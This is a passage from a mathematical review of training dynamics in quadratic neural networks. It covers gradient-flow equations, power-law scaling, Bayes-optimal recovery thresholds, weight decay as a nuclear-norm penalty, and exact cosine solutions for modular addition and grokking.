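The rank of S never changes at any finite time, because the exponentials and the inverse are invertible matrices. Once S₀ is fixed, width beyond d has no effect. A network with 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units computes the same function throughout training as one with 100 hidden units that starts from the same S₀. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this compression for models that are quadratic in their parameters.

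Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived the equation for the training loss on a finite data set, dS/dt = −2(GS + SG), where G = Σ_μ e_μ x_μx_μᵀ is the matrix from the previous section. The equation is still closed because the errors e_μ depend on the weights only through S. Averaging over Gaussian inputs turns G into a multiple of S − B, which gives the Riccati form.

No such equation in S exists for ReLU, because S does not determine what a ReLU network computes. With one input and one unit, the weights 1 and −1 both give S = 1, but the outputs are max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If the teacher is max(0, x), the first student already fits it and does not change, while gradient flow shrinks the second student's weight to zero. S therefore changes at different rates in the two networks, even though it starts at the same value. For Gaussian inputs, one would have to track the inner products between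 the weight vectors of all pairs of units, including the teacher's, which enter the equations through nonlinear functions of the angles between those vectors.

### One direction at a time

Suppose that S₀ has the same eigenvectors as B. The matrix equation then splits into one equation for each eigenvector. If B has the eigenvalue λ in that direction and S has s,

ds/dt = 16s(λ − s), with solution s(t) = λ / [1 + (λ/s₀ − 1) e^(−16λt)].

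This is the logistic curve that Saxe and colleagues found for the modes of a linear network. While s is small it grows like e^(16λt), so a stronger direction grows faster. It reaches half its final value at

t = ln(λ/s₀ − 1) / (16λ).

The rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes 0.27/λ, whatever the starting value. The table gives the times for a teacher with four eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalue λ | Half-time, s₀ = 10⁻³ | Half-time, s₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Duration of the rise |
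|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 3.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 7.20 | 2.75 |

With s₀ = 10⁻³, the second direction starts to rise before the first has finished, and the loss falls fairly smoothly. With s₀ = 10⁻⁶, the first rise ends at about t = 1.0 and the second begins at about 1.37. The loss stays at 2.65 until about t = 0.7, drops to 0.65, and barely moves between the two rises before it falls again. Reducing s₀ lengthens the waiting times in proportion to ln(1/s₀) but doesn't change the rises, so the loss curve looks more and more like a staircase.

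The plateaus occur when gradient descent passes near saddle points. The gradient is zero at W = 0, and near that point the weights grow slowly because their growth rate is proportional to their size. After the network has learned some directions, the weights along the remaining directions are still small and grow slowly for the same reason.

Training with the tangent kernel has no such order, because it reduces the error in all trace-free components of S at the same rate, however strong they are in the teacher.

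Random initial weights do not share the eigenvectors of B. This helps training, because in the aligned case an eigenvalue that starts at zero stays there, so a narrow network aligned with weak directions would never find the strong ones. It also makes the analysis harder, since the directions now interact. Ben Arous and colleagues handle this with a property of the Riccati equation: a solution that starts larger than another, meaning that their difference is positive semidefinite, stays larger. They place the random start between two diagonal ones, whose equations separate, and show that the solutions from both bounds approach the same limit as d grows. The overlap between the student and one teacher direction need not rise steadily, and in one of their examples it rises and falls before settling.

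### Extra units and the missing constant

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, study the same flow without the trainable constant. The student must then also match the teacher's average output, which adds a term to the equation:

dS/dt = 8(BS + SB − 2S²) + 8 tr(B − S) S.

In the aligned case each eigenvalue grows at the rate 16(λ − s) + 8 tr(B − S), so the directions affect one another through the trace. Even where the teacher's eigenvalue is zero, the student's eigenvalue grows at first and has to shrink later. Equations of this type come from population ecology and are called Lotka–Volterra equations. Ziyin and colleagues read the eigenvalues as the abundances of competing species.

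Let m* be the width of the teacher, with m* ≤ d. Martin and colleagues prove that, as with a trainable constant, gradient flow from a random start recovers B if m ≥ m* and otherwise finds the m strongest directions. In the second case, the student makes each eigenvalue too large by

τ = (sum of the omitted eigenvalues) / (m + 2).

For a teacher with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a student with one unit, τ is 0.25, so the student learns an eigenvalue of 1.25 instead of 1. The excess makes up for part of the missing average output. If the student also had a trainable constant, τ would be zero.

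Units beyond m* do not change the end point of training, but they do change the final approach to it. Let λ_min be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of B. In the time units used here, the loss falls like

- e^(−32λ_min t) if m and m* are both at least d,
- e^(−16λ_min t) if m = m* < d,
- 1/t² if m and d are both larger than m*.

The slow case arises because the surplus units' part of S has target eigenvalue zero. This part follows ds/dt = −16s², so it shrinks only like 1/(16t). If the initial weights are very small and the network has a trainable constant, it is negligible from the start.

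Martin and colleagues also let m and m* grow in proportion to d, with orthonormal weight vectors for the teacher and the initial student. Each teacher eigenvalue is then 1/m*, so the learning time is proportional to d. They measure success by the normalised overlap between S and B, which is 1 for perfect recovery. The overlap ends at √(m/m*) if m < m* and at 1 otherwise. For example, with m = d/4 and m* = d/2, it rises from 0.35 at the random start to 0.71.

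### From steps to a power law

A staircase seems hard to reconcile with the smooth learning curves of large models. The two fit together if the teacher has many directions of gradually decreasing strength. Suppose λ_j = j^(−α) with α above 1/2, and start from tiny weights. Direction j appears at a time of about Lj^α/16, where L is the logarithm of the ratio between final and initial size and varies little from one direction to the next. By time t the network has therefore learned about

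J = (16t/L)^(1/α)

directions. The loss still contains the others:

2 Σ_(j>J) j^(−2α) ≈ 2J^(1−2α)/(2α − 1), which is proportional to t^(−(2α−1)/α).

Each term of the sum disappears suddenly, but the terms disappear at different times and the later ones are small. A student with m units cannot learn more than m directions, so its loss stops falling at a level proportional to m^(1−2α). For α = 1, doubling the training time halves the loss until it reaches this level, and doubling the width halves the level.

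Ben Arous and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem for a teacher of width m* ≈ d^β, with β between 0 and 1, the centred activation z² − 1 and output weights j^(−α). They measure time in units that grow like log d, the time a random start needs to escape its first plateau. In these units, the student's overlap with direction j jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 1/λ_j, and the risk, normalised to start at 1, is

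R(t) = 1 − Σ_(j≤m) λ_j² · [1 if t ≥ 1/λ_j, otherwise 0] / Σ_j λ_j².

For α above 1/2, this gives

R ≈ t^(−(2α−1)/α) + m^(−(2α−1)),

up to constant factors. The theorem takes d to infinity with m fixed, and its probability of holding approaches 1 as m grows.

For α below 1/2, the squares of the output weights do not have a finite sum, and most of the signal lies in the many weak directions. The student then needs a width proportional to m*, and the time unit becomes m* log d. With φ = m/m*, the risk is the larger of

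1 − C t^((1−2α)/α) and 1 − φ^(1−2α),

or zero if both are negative. For α = 0.25, a student half as wide as the teacher retains 29% of the initial risk. At α = 0 all directions have the same strength, so they appear together and the curve has a single sharp drop.

For stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step, t becomes the number of steps multiplied by the step size η. When α is above 1/2, η has to be about 1/d up to logarithmic factors, so the law in time is also a law in samples:

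R ≈ (n/d)^(−(2α−1)/α) + m^(−(2α−1)).

The proof uses the modified algorithm described earlier, but the risk also followed a power law in the simulation of ordinary SGD with α = 1.

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) obtain the same exponents in time and width for even activations without a quadratic component (information exponent above 2). Only the plateaus differ, with a duration that scales as a power of d instead of log d. The directions hardly interact, which simplifies the proof.

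The scaling law in the number of samples depends on how one chooses the step size η. Noise from individual examples limits η, and a weak direction needs a smaller η than a strong one. To learn the first j directions, one can take η proportional to j^(−α), which requires a number of samples proportional to j^(2α). The loss then falls with exponent (2α − 1)/(2α), half the exponent for a fixed step size. The slower law is still better, because each fixed step size gives a steep curve that starts late, and the slower law connects the lowest points of these curves.

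A fixed amount of computation, proportional to mt, can be divided between width m and training time t by setting the two terms of the risk equal. This gives m ≈ t^(1/α), and the loss then scales as the computation to the power −(2α − 1)/(1 + α). Ren and colleagues tested this for α = 0.8 with a fourth-degree activation, 1,024 teacher units and d = 2,048. The measured slope was slightly steeper than the predicted −1/3, which they attribute to the finite number of teacher units.

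The table lists the exponent with which the loss falls in each case.

| α | Training time | Width | Computation | Samples, best step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

### A fixed data set

These laws assume a new example at every step. Girardin and colleagues instead consider the best fit to n fixed examples with noisy labels. They find that the learned matrix looks like the teacher's matrix plus a random symmetric noise matrix. Weight decay then subtracts a constant from all eigenvalues, and a network of width m keeps only the m largest positive ones.

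This picture explains the rates given earlier. If the teacher's eigenvalues are j^(−γ), the eigenvalues of the noise matrix reach about √(d/n). A direction stands out from the noise only if j^(−γ) is larger, which is true for the first

J ≈ (n/d)^(1/(2γ))

directions. The directions that remain hidden contribute an error of about J^(1−2γ) = (d/n)^(1−1/(2γ)). Each unit beyond J fits a noise eigenvalue and adds about d/n. The exponent 1 − 1/(2γ) is the one that Ren and colleagues found for the best step size.

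With weak weight decay, the error can fall a second time as the width grows. In the earlier example with γ = 1 and n = 100d, the error first falls to about 0.1 at ten units and then rises. If d is above roughly 30,000, the error peaks at 100 units, up to constant factors. There the network has as many weights as examples and fits every noisy label, and its error is about as large as that of a network that has learned nothing. Beyond that width, the noise spreads over more and smaller eigenvalues, and the error falls like 100/m until it returns to 0.1 at about 1,000 units and stays there.

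Networks with 10 and 1,000 units thus have the same rate in this example, and which one is better depends on constants. In experiments at d = 400, Girardin and colleagues found that the wide network performed better when the labels had little noise. With more data, from n ≈ d^(13/9) for γ = 1, the narrow network has the better rate. Training at full width and then keeping only the largest eigenvalues of S also reaches the best rate, and the training problem is convex in S.

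These formulas describe the global minimum of the loss, which gradient descent on a narrow network might not reach. But when n grows like d² and m like d, they agree with the equations that Martin and colleagues derived in 2026 for the end point of gradient flow. That analysis, which is also not fully rigorous, starts from the training dynamics and reduces them to the Riccati equation above, with a noisy matrix in place of B.

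*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* reports the same pattern outside the quadratic case. It finds that the error falls with width, with exponent 2γ − 1, up to a critical width and then rises. At the best width, the error falls with n, first with exponent 1 − 1/(2γ) and later with exponent 1.

### Scaling laws in large models

Engineers plan the training of large language models with empirical power laws that relate the loss to model size, data and computation. Results on quadratic networks are good evidence that the loss can follow such a smooth curve even when the network learns individual features suddenly. Earlier explanations assumed that a model learns many skills, each in a separate step. In a quadratic network, the steps follow from the training equations, even though the units can move towards any direction and influence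 one another.

These results are much weaker evidence about the exponents. The theorems assume that the teacher's eigenvalues decay as a power law, at a rate set by α or γ, and every exponent of the loss above is a function of that rate. The theory does not predict whether language or images have such a spectrum, or with what exponent. Ziyin and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption. They trained a tanh network in which each unit received one Fourier component of the input, with strengths that decayed as a power law, and the loss followed the predicted power law. A standard network trained on the raw input for the same task did not show one.

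The analysis also separates how fast the network learns feature k from how much learning that feature reduces the loss, which are linked for a Gaussian teacher. If the learning speed decays as k^(−a) and the loss reduction as k^(−b), the loss falls with time t as t^(−(b − 1)/a). For a quadratic network with Gaussian inputs of equal variance, a = α and b = 2α. Real inputs have unequal variances, so a and b need not be linked.

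Fitting a single measured slope is therefore weak evidence for the model, since some value of α will match it. The Gaussian theory makes a stricter prediction, that if the loss falls with exponent w in the width, it must fall with exponent 2w/(1 + w) in training time and w/(1 + w) in samples. Measurements that violate this relation would rule out the simple version of the model. Agreement would still not show that features are being learned, because, as Ren and colleagues note, analyses of stochastic gradient descent on linear models lead to a matching exponent in samples.

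Experiments have extended the result to other activations, but only for networks with the same kind of teacher. Ben Arous and colleagues trained networks with an activation that has a linear and a quadratic part. After an initial drop, the loss fell with exponent 1.08 for α = 1 and 1.38 for α = 1.5, compared with 1 and 1.33 in the quadratic theory. ReLU networks behaved similarly until late in training, when the slope changed.

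Ziyin and colleagues give a reason to expect related dynamics in other architectures. If a layer is a smooth sum over interchangeable units, and the gradient for each unit is zero when its weights are zero, then the layer's output is approximately quadratic in the weights when they are small. Common forms of attention and convolution meet these conditions. In the researchers' experiments, the quadratic approximation matched such layers almost exactly when the initial weights had a scale of 0.01, but differed visibly at 0.2.

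Ziyin and colleagues predict the loss within one training run, whereas most scaling laws for language models describe how the final loss depends on model size and data. Online training, where each example appears once, is closer to how language models learn than repeated training on a fixed set, but the theory still assumes one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and squared error. Girardin and colleagues state that they do not claim their exact exponents carry over to realistic deep networks.

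## Networks as wide as their input: optimal and regularised learning

The scaling laws of the previous section say how fast the test error falls but leave constant factors open. Theorists can calculate the error itself when the width grows in proportion to the input dimension and the number of examples in proportion to its square:

m = κd and n = αd²,

with κ and α fixed while d goes to infinity. With d = 100, κ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, a network of 50 units has 5,000 input weights and 3,000 training examples.

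The infinite-width limit does not cover this regime because it keeps d and n fixed. The expansion in 1/m does not apply either, because its corrections grow with n and the ratio n/m = αd/κ goes to infinity here. The matrix S has up to κd nonzero eigenvalues, too many to track individually, so the theory describes their distribution.

### From examples to a noisy matrix

Maillard and colleagues consider a teacher with m hidden units that computes xᵀS*x/d, where S* = (1/m) Σ_k w_k w_kᵀ. The weights w_k and the inputs x have independent standard Gaussian entries. The learner knows the width, the weight distribution and the noise level, but not the weights. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected test error of any method, averages the outputs of all possible teachers, weighted by their posterior probability given the data.

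Each label is a linear measurement of S*. Subtracting the mean label and multiplying by √d turns it into

y_μ = ⟨Z_μ, S*⟩ + noise, with Z_μ = (x_μx_μᵀ − I)/√d,

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and the noise has variance s². The trace of S* drops out because it is almost the same for every random teacher.

The matrices Z_μ are far from Gaussian, since each has one large eigenvalue of about √d. But if S has bounded eigenvalues, ⟨Z_μ, S⟩ is a sum of small contributions from many directions, so it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Maillard and colleagues therefore replace every Z_μ with a symmetric Gaussian matrix that has the same variances. This step requires a wide teacher, because the output of a single unit is the square of one Gaussian variable.

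With Gaussian measurements, estimating S* from the examples is as hard as estimating it from one noisy copy,

R = S* + √t G.

Here G is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/d off the diagonal and 2/d on it. If Ŝ is the estimate and e = ‖S* − Ŝ‖²/d its error, the noise level is

t = (s² + 2e)/(4α).

The numerator is the variance of the error in predicting a new label with Ŝ. The label noise contributes s², and the error in Ŝ contributes 2e.

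Estimating S* from R is a matrix-denoising problem. Because neither G nor the random teacher favours any direction, the best estimate keeps the eigenvectors of R and changes only its eigenvalues. It replaces each eigenvalue λ by

λ − 2t h(λ), with h(λ) = ∫ ρ_t(u)/(λ − u) du,

where ρ_t is the density of the eigenvalues of R, and the integral is a principal value. Noise spreads the eigenvalues out, and this correction pulls each one back towards the others. The remaining error is

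e = t − (4π²/3) t² ∫ ρ_t(λ)³ dλ.

Eliminating e from the formulas for t and e leaves one equation for the single number t:

1 − 2α + s²/(2t) = (4π²/3) t ∫ ρ_t(λ)³ dλ.

The equation depends on the teacher only through ρ_t, which can be computed from the eigenvalues of S* using random-matrix theory. For κ = 0.5, half of those eigenvalues are zero, and the others lie between 0.17 and 5.83. The solution t gives the error e = 2αt − s²/2. Without any data, the best guess is Ŝ = I, with e = 1/κ, so the normalised error κe starts at 1.

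### The noiseless recovery threshold

Without label noise, t = e/(2α), where e is the denoising error. When t is small, e ≈ ct for a constant c. If 2α is larger than c, each round of denoising lowers both e and t, and the error shrinks to zero. Exact recovery therefore starts at α = c/2.

To find c, suppose κ is below 1. A little noise spreads the (1 − κ)d zero eigenvalues of S* into a narrow semicircle around zero, well away from the others. Only this cluster is dense enough to contribute to t∫ρ_t³ as t goes to zero, and it makes the right-hand side of the equation equal to (1 − κ)². So c = 1 − (1 − κ)², and the threshold is

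α = κ − κ²/2 for κ ≤ 1, and α = 1/2 for κ ≥ 1.

This agrees with the number of free parameters in a symmetric matrix of rank m, md − m(m−1)/2, which is (κ − κ²/2)d² to leading order. For 100 inputs and a teacher with 50 units, about 3,750 examples are enough, compared with about 5,000 for an arbitrary symmetric matrix.

The formula also describes the error before recovery. For a teacher with κ close to zero, no method predicts better than the average label until n reaches md/2. With r = n/(md) between 1/2 and 1, the normalised error is 4r(1 − r). For a very wide teacher, the normalised error is 1 − 2α, the same as for linear regression on the products x_k x_l. In that limit S* − I looks like a Gaussian matrix, which has no further structure to exploit. With label noise, the threshold disappears and the error falls smoothly towards zero.

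### An algorithm that reaches the optimum

The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all possible teachers, which is impractical to do directly. Maillard and colleagues give an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that avoids the averaging. It starts from a random estimate Ŝ and repeats three operations:

1. Predict every label from Ŝ, with a correction for having used the same examples in earlier rounds.
2. Add a weighted sum of the matrices Z_μ to Ŝ, with weights proportional to the prediction errors. The result behaves like the noisy matrix R.
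3. Denoise this matrix with the eigenvalue formula above, and take the result as the new Ŝ.

In simulations with κ = 0.5, the average error over eight runs agreed closely with the theory at d = 100 and d = 200, with and without noise. The equations that track the algorithm had a single fixed point in every case Maillard and colleagues examined, which suggests that the algorithm always reaches the optimum. A teacher with one unit is harder for message passing, which requires more than the d examples that determine the teacher in principle.

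### Gradient descent and the average over starting points

Maillard and colleagues also used gradient descent to train students of the same width as the teacher, drawing the initial weights from the same distribution as the teacher's. At κ = 0.5 the problem is not convex in S, so one might expect gradient descent to do much worse than the optimum.

Without noise, a student trained by gradient descent had almost exactly twice the Bayes-optimal error. Averaging the predictions of students trained on the same data from 64 different starting points reduced the error to the optimum. We would expect the factor of two if gradient descent ended at a random draw from the posterior distribution. The teacher and the student would then be two independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. The posterior average has an error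 equal to the variance.

The claim that gradient descent samples the posterior is a conjecture based on experiments at a single value of κ. In support of it, Maillard and colleagues argue heuristically that the data determine the part of S that is a combination of the matrices x_μx_μᵀ, while the rest depends on the starting point and averaging would set it to zero. This argument cannot be the whole explanation for a narrow teacher, because keeping only the part determined by the data gives the linear-regression estimate. At κ = 0.5 and α = 0.375, that estimate has a normalised error of 0.25, whereas the optimal error is zero.

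With noisy labels, even the averaged students do worse than the optimum, because gradient descent minimises the training error and so fits some of the noise. For κ = 0.5 and moderate noise, all starting points led to the same function once α exceeded about 0.3, so averaging no longer helped.

### What has a proof

Maillard and colleagues derived their error formula with the non-rigorous replica method from statistical physics and sketched a possible proof. Xu, Maillard and colleagues proved the formula by a different method in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025).

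Xu and colleagues first rotate the real measurement matrices into Gaussian ones, using cos(u) Z_μ + sin(u) G_μ with u running from 0 to π/2, and show that the limiting information about S* stays the same throughout. They then use a second interpolation to connect the Gaussian problem to matrix denoising. At one end the learner has only the labels, and at the other it has a noisy copy of S* and a set of simple scalar measurements. Earlier proofs of this kind dealt with signals whose entries are independent. The entries of S* are not, so the proof uses an inequality that bounds how much a smooth function of the eigenvalues of S* can fluctuate.

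The theorem covers every κ except 1 and assumes some noise on the labels. The optimal error for weak noise is also an upper bound on the optimal error for noiseless labels, because a learner can always add noise to them. The theorem concerns only the optimal error and does not show that GAMP-RIE or gradient descent attains it.

Xu and colleagues also point out that constant and linear terms in the teacher are very easy to learn. A simple estimate finds them as long as the number of examples grows faster than d, which can be far fewer than d². Biases add both terms to the teacher's output, so a teacher with biases is not much harder to learn than one without.

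### Weight decay as a nuclear-norm penalty

GAMP-RIE uses the teacher's width, the distribution of its weights and the noise level. Ordinary training has only a loss and perhaps a weight-decay penalty γ‖W‖². For a quadratic network with all output weights equal to 1, S = Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ, and

‖W‖² = Σ_j ‖w_j‖² = Σ_j tr(w_j w_jᵀ) = tr S.

S is positive semidefinite, so its trace is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues, which is its nuclear norm. If m ≥ d, every positive semidefinite S comes from some W, and training with weight decay is equivalent to minimising

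Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² + γ tr S

over positive semidefinite matrices. This problem is convex in S.

Weight decay penalises the trace of S, which favours low rank. Suppose one matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and another has d eigenvalues equal to 1/√d. Both have squared entries that sum to 1, so the penalty ‖S‖² of linear ridge regression is the same for both. Their traces are 1 and √d, so weight decay penalises the second √d times as much.

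When the output weights take both signs, S = P − N, where P and N collect the positive and negative units, and ‖W‖² = tr P + tr N. By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least the nuclear norm of S, with equality when P and N are the positive and negative parts of S. The equivalence between weight decay and a nuclear-norm penalty on S then requires at least d units of each sign and fixed output weights. If the a_j are also trained with weight decay, a unit that contributes an eigenvalue of size c adds at least 3(c/2)^(2/3) to the penalty. This penalty favours low rank even more strongly, but it is not convex.

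### The test error under weight decay

*The Nuclear Route* derives the test error of the global minimum for students with m ≥ d and a teacher of width m* = κ*d. The activation is the centred square, and the output weights are all equal. The result has the same structure as the Bayes-optimal theory. The examples act like a noisy copy R of the teacher's matrix, with t = (s² + 2e)/(4α) as before. The denoising step is now the shrinkage by weight decay described in the previous section, which replaces each eigenvalue λ of R by

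max(λ − θ, 0).

The cut-off θ depends on the weight decay through

γ√(m/d) = 2θ(2α − ∂J/∂t), with J = ∫_θ^∞ (λ − θ)² ρ_t(λ) dλ,

where γ is the weight decay for output weights of size 1/√m and inputs scaled by 1/√d. The width m appears only in the product γ√(m/d). A student with m = d and one with m = 100d reach the same test error if their weight decay is matched, even though the second may have many more weights than there are examples. Because S has a limited rank after the cut-off, the result also holds for students narrower than d, as long as they have at least as many units as the learned matrix has nonzero eigenvalues.

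Wide students have no spurious minima, so the theory should also describe gradient descent. In simulations with d = 300, κ* = 0.2 and noiseless labels, the test errors of gradient descent matched the predictions, even where the errors were very small. With noisy labels, results from a solver for the convex problem matched the predictions at d = 50.

### The cost of not knowing the teacher

The constant c from the recovery argument shows how much worse weight decay is than the optimal method. When the teacher's κ* is close to zero, the best cut-off is θ = 2√t, because the noise in R has eigenvalues up to 2√t and this cut-off removes them all. It also subtracts 2√t from every eigenvalue of the teacher, which adds 4κ*t to the optimal method's error of 2κ*t, for a total of 6κ*t. Recovery therefore starts at α = 3κ* instead of κ*, or at 3m*d examples instead of m*d. The factor of three remains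 when the labels are noisy and there are many examples. The error is then 3s²/2 divided by n/(m*d), and the Bayes-optimal error is s²/2 divided by the same ratio.

The table gives sample sizes in units of d², for noiseless labels. The weight-decay column assumes vanishingly small decay, so that training finds the exact fit with the smallest trace. The next column gives the sample sizes above which the teacher is the only exact fit, so no weight decay is needed. The last column is for linear regression on the products x_k x_l, which is what kernel methods do in this setting.

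| Teacher width m*/d | Optimal recovery | Recovery with weight decay | Only one exact fit | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.274 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.298 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.340 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the narrow teachers in the table, the factor is closer to two than to three, because it approaches its small-κ* limit slowly. Linear regression has the same normalised error, 1 − 2α, for every teacher, because each example fixes one of about d²/2 unknown entries whatever the teacher's width. With κ* = 0.2 and α = 0.3, a network with slight weight decay recovers the teacher exactly, while linear regression still has 40% of the initial error.

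The sample size needed for a unique fit is (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4, which is below 1/2 because S must be positive semidefinite. S has (d − m*)²/2 entries in the d − m* directions that the teacher does not depend on, and this constraint halves the number of them that the data must determine. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, whose count appeared in the section on the loss landscape, assumed that the data need not determine any of these entries. Their threshold in this regime is therefore κ* − κ*²/2, the same as for optimal recovery.

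*The Nuclear Route* rejects that formula for wide teachers because it gives a value below 1/4 for small κ*, whereas a network can fit even random labels until n reaches d²/4. This objection applies to the centred activation. With z² itself, the labels also reveal the trace of S, and d independent inputs are enough to rule out every alternative to a zero teacher. Every exact fit then has nearly the same trace as the teacher, so a unique fit should require about as many examples as recovery with weight decay. That is still more than the formula gives, so the formula is probably too low for wide teachers with either activation.

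### Noisy labels and double descent

With noisy labels and very small weight decay, the test error peaks at the number of examples where the student can only just fit all the labels, then falls again as more are added, a pattern called double descent. The peak becomes sharp only as the weight decay goes to zero. At the peak, only one positive semidefinite matrix fits the labels, so it has to fit all their noise too. *The Nuclear Route* finds that the peak's position depends on the teacher. It is at (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4 for weak noise and moves down to 1/4 as the noise grows. In linear regression, the peak is at 1/2 for every teacher.

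Martin and colleagues (2026) derive the same double descent from gradient flow and extend the theory to narrower students. With weight decay, gradient flow reaches the best positive semidefinite matrix as long as the student is wider than some critical width below d, and narrower students end with a higher loss. They derive the recovery threshold as a function of the teacher's and student's widths for vanishing weight decay, but only conjecture it for zero weight decay. The analysis uses Gaussian measurement matrices and some simplifying assumptions about the long-time behaviour, which they checked numerically.

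### Gaussian inputs and a matching teacher

All of these results rely on ⟨Z_μ, S⟩ being nearly Gaussian. Xu and colleagues require its distribution to approach that of a Gaussian measurement uniformly over all S with bounded eigenvalues, a condition that standard Gaussian inputs satisfy. The first two moments of Z_μ must also match those of the Gaussian matrix, which rules out inputs with strongly correlated entries, such as the pixels of natural images. *The Nuclear Route* mentions a possible way around this, modelling real data by a mixture of Gaussians with matching means and covariances, but does not carry it out.

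The student must also be able to represent the teacher, or the error stays above zero however many examples there are. This happens when the labels contain terms of degree higher than two, which act as extra label noise, or when the teacher has negative eigenvalues and the student has only positive output weights.

The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest error achievable by a learner that knows the teacher's distribution, and GAMP-RIE uses this distribution in its denoising formula. Weight decay requires only a choice of γ, and *The Nuclear Route* covers teachers with any well-behaved distribution of eigenvalues. It gives explicit thresholds for random Gaussian weights and expects them to hold for other teachers whose nonzero eigenvalues are bounded away from zero. The power-law teachers of the previous section violate this condition because their eigenvalues become arbitrarily small.

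## Exact solutions for modular addition

The error formulas for wide networks assume Gaussian inputs and a quadratic teacher. Modular addition has neither, but one can write down the weights of a quadratic network that solves it. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the network must predict a + b mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, if p = 97, the answer for 90 and 10 is 3.

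Each number enters as a one-hot vector, which has p entries, all zero except for a 1 at the position of the number. The two vectors together make d = 2p inputs. The network has one output for each possible answer c and predicts the answer with the largest output. With one-hot inputs, hidden unit j just adds two of its weights, u_j(a) + v_j(b). With the square activation, no biases and output weights r_j(c), the network computes

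f_c(a, b) = Σ_j r_j(c) (u_j(a) + v_j(b))².

### Grokking

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained this network by plain gradient descent on the squared error, with 49% of the p² pairs as training data and no weight decay. The network soon fitted all the training pairs, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed near zero until much later, when it rose abruptly. This delayed jump is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 for small transformers.

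Gromov found that the network never generalises below some critical fraction of training pairs. With many pairs, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising can disappear, which is why *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for p = 97.

Lazy training cannot produce the jump. Under the tangent kernel derived earlier, two pairs influence each other according to how many numbers they share. Only training pairs with the same a or the same b therefore help the kernel separate the possible answers for an unseen pair (a, b). None of these has the answer a + b, because changing one number changes the sum. The kernel tends to score the correct answer below average, however well it fits the training data. Gromov also reports that infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime do not grok. Gromov's own network multiplies its output by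 1/m, so its hidden weights keep changing at any width.

### The cosine solution

Gromov's explicit weights are cosines. Each unit has a frequency ω = 2πk/p, with k between 1 and (p − 1)/2 for odd p, and two phases φ and ψ:

u(a) = cos(ωa + φ), v(b) = cos(ωb + ψ), r(c) = cos(ωc + φ + ψ).

Write A = ωa + φ and B = ωb + ψ. The unit squares the sum of the two cosines, which gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

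The last term comes from the cross term 2 cos A cos B and depends on a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight gives

½cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ).

The phases cancel in the first of these two cosine terms, which equals ½ at the correct answer for every frequency. At a wrong answer, its sign varies with the frequency. Over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the cosines of ω(a + b − c) add up to (p − 1)/2 if c is correct and to −½ otherwise.

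Every other product of the squared sum with the output weight still contains φ or ψ, so these terms largely cancel across units if the phases are random. With m units spread evenly over the frequencies, the correct output is about m/2 and the others are close to zero. The leftover terms have a total variance of about 1 per unit, so they add noise of size √m to each output. Relative to the signal, the noise is 2/√m, or 0.1 for 400 units and 0.02 for 10,000.

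Gromov found that the constructed network's test accuracy rises with width until it reaches 100%. Trained networks reach 100% at smaller widths because the optimiser can tune the phases, which the construction draws at random. In the trained networks, the output phase was close to φ + ψ for most units.

Well-chosen phases remove the noise completely. Each frequency gets eight units, numbered j = 0 to 7, with φ = πj/4 and ψ = πj/2. Every leftover term has a phase that is a multiple of πj/4 for which the eight contributions sum to zero. This takes 4(p − 1) units, or 384 for p = 97, and the network outputs the correct table exactly, up to scale and an additive constant.

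The same construction works for any task of the form g(a) + h(b) mod p, such as a² + b², with g(a) and h(b) replacing a and b in the cosines. It does not extend to three summands, because a square contains products of at most two inputs, and the correct table for a + b + c′ mod p is uncorrelated with every function of only two of the numbers. A two-layer quadratic network fit to the full table with squared error can therefore do no better than a constant. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that wide trained networks do learn sums of four numbers, again with periodic weights, for p = 11 and 5,000 hidden units.

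### Why a single frequency per unit

Many other weights also fit the table. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain the preference for cosines by the margin, the gap between the correct output and the largest wrong one. An earlier theorem shows that, in training with cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) and a penalty on the weights, the global minimum approaches the largest margin possible for weights of a given size as the penalty shrinks to zero.

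Their proof starts from the margin that one unit contributes, averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers. It equals

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ_(k≠0) û(k) v̂(k) r̂(−k),

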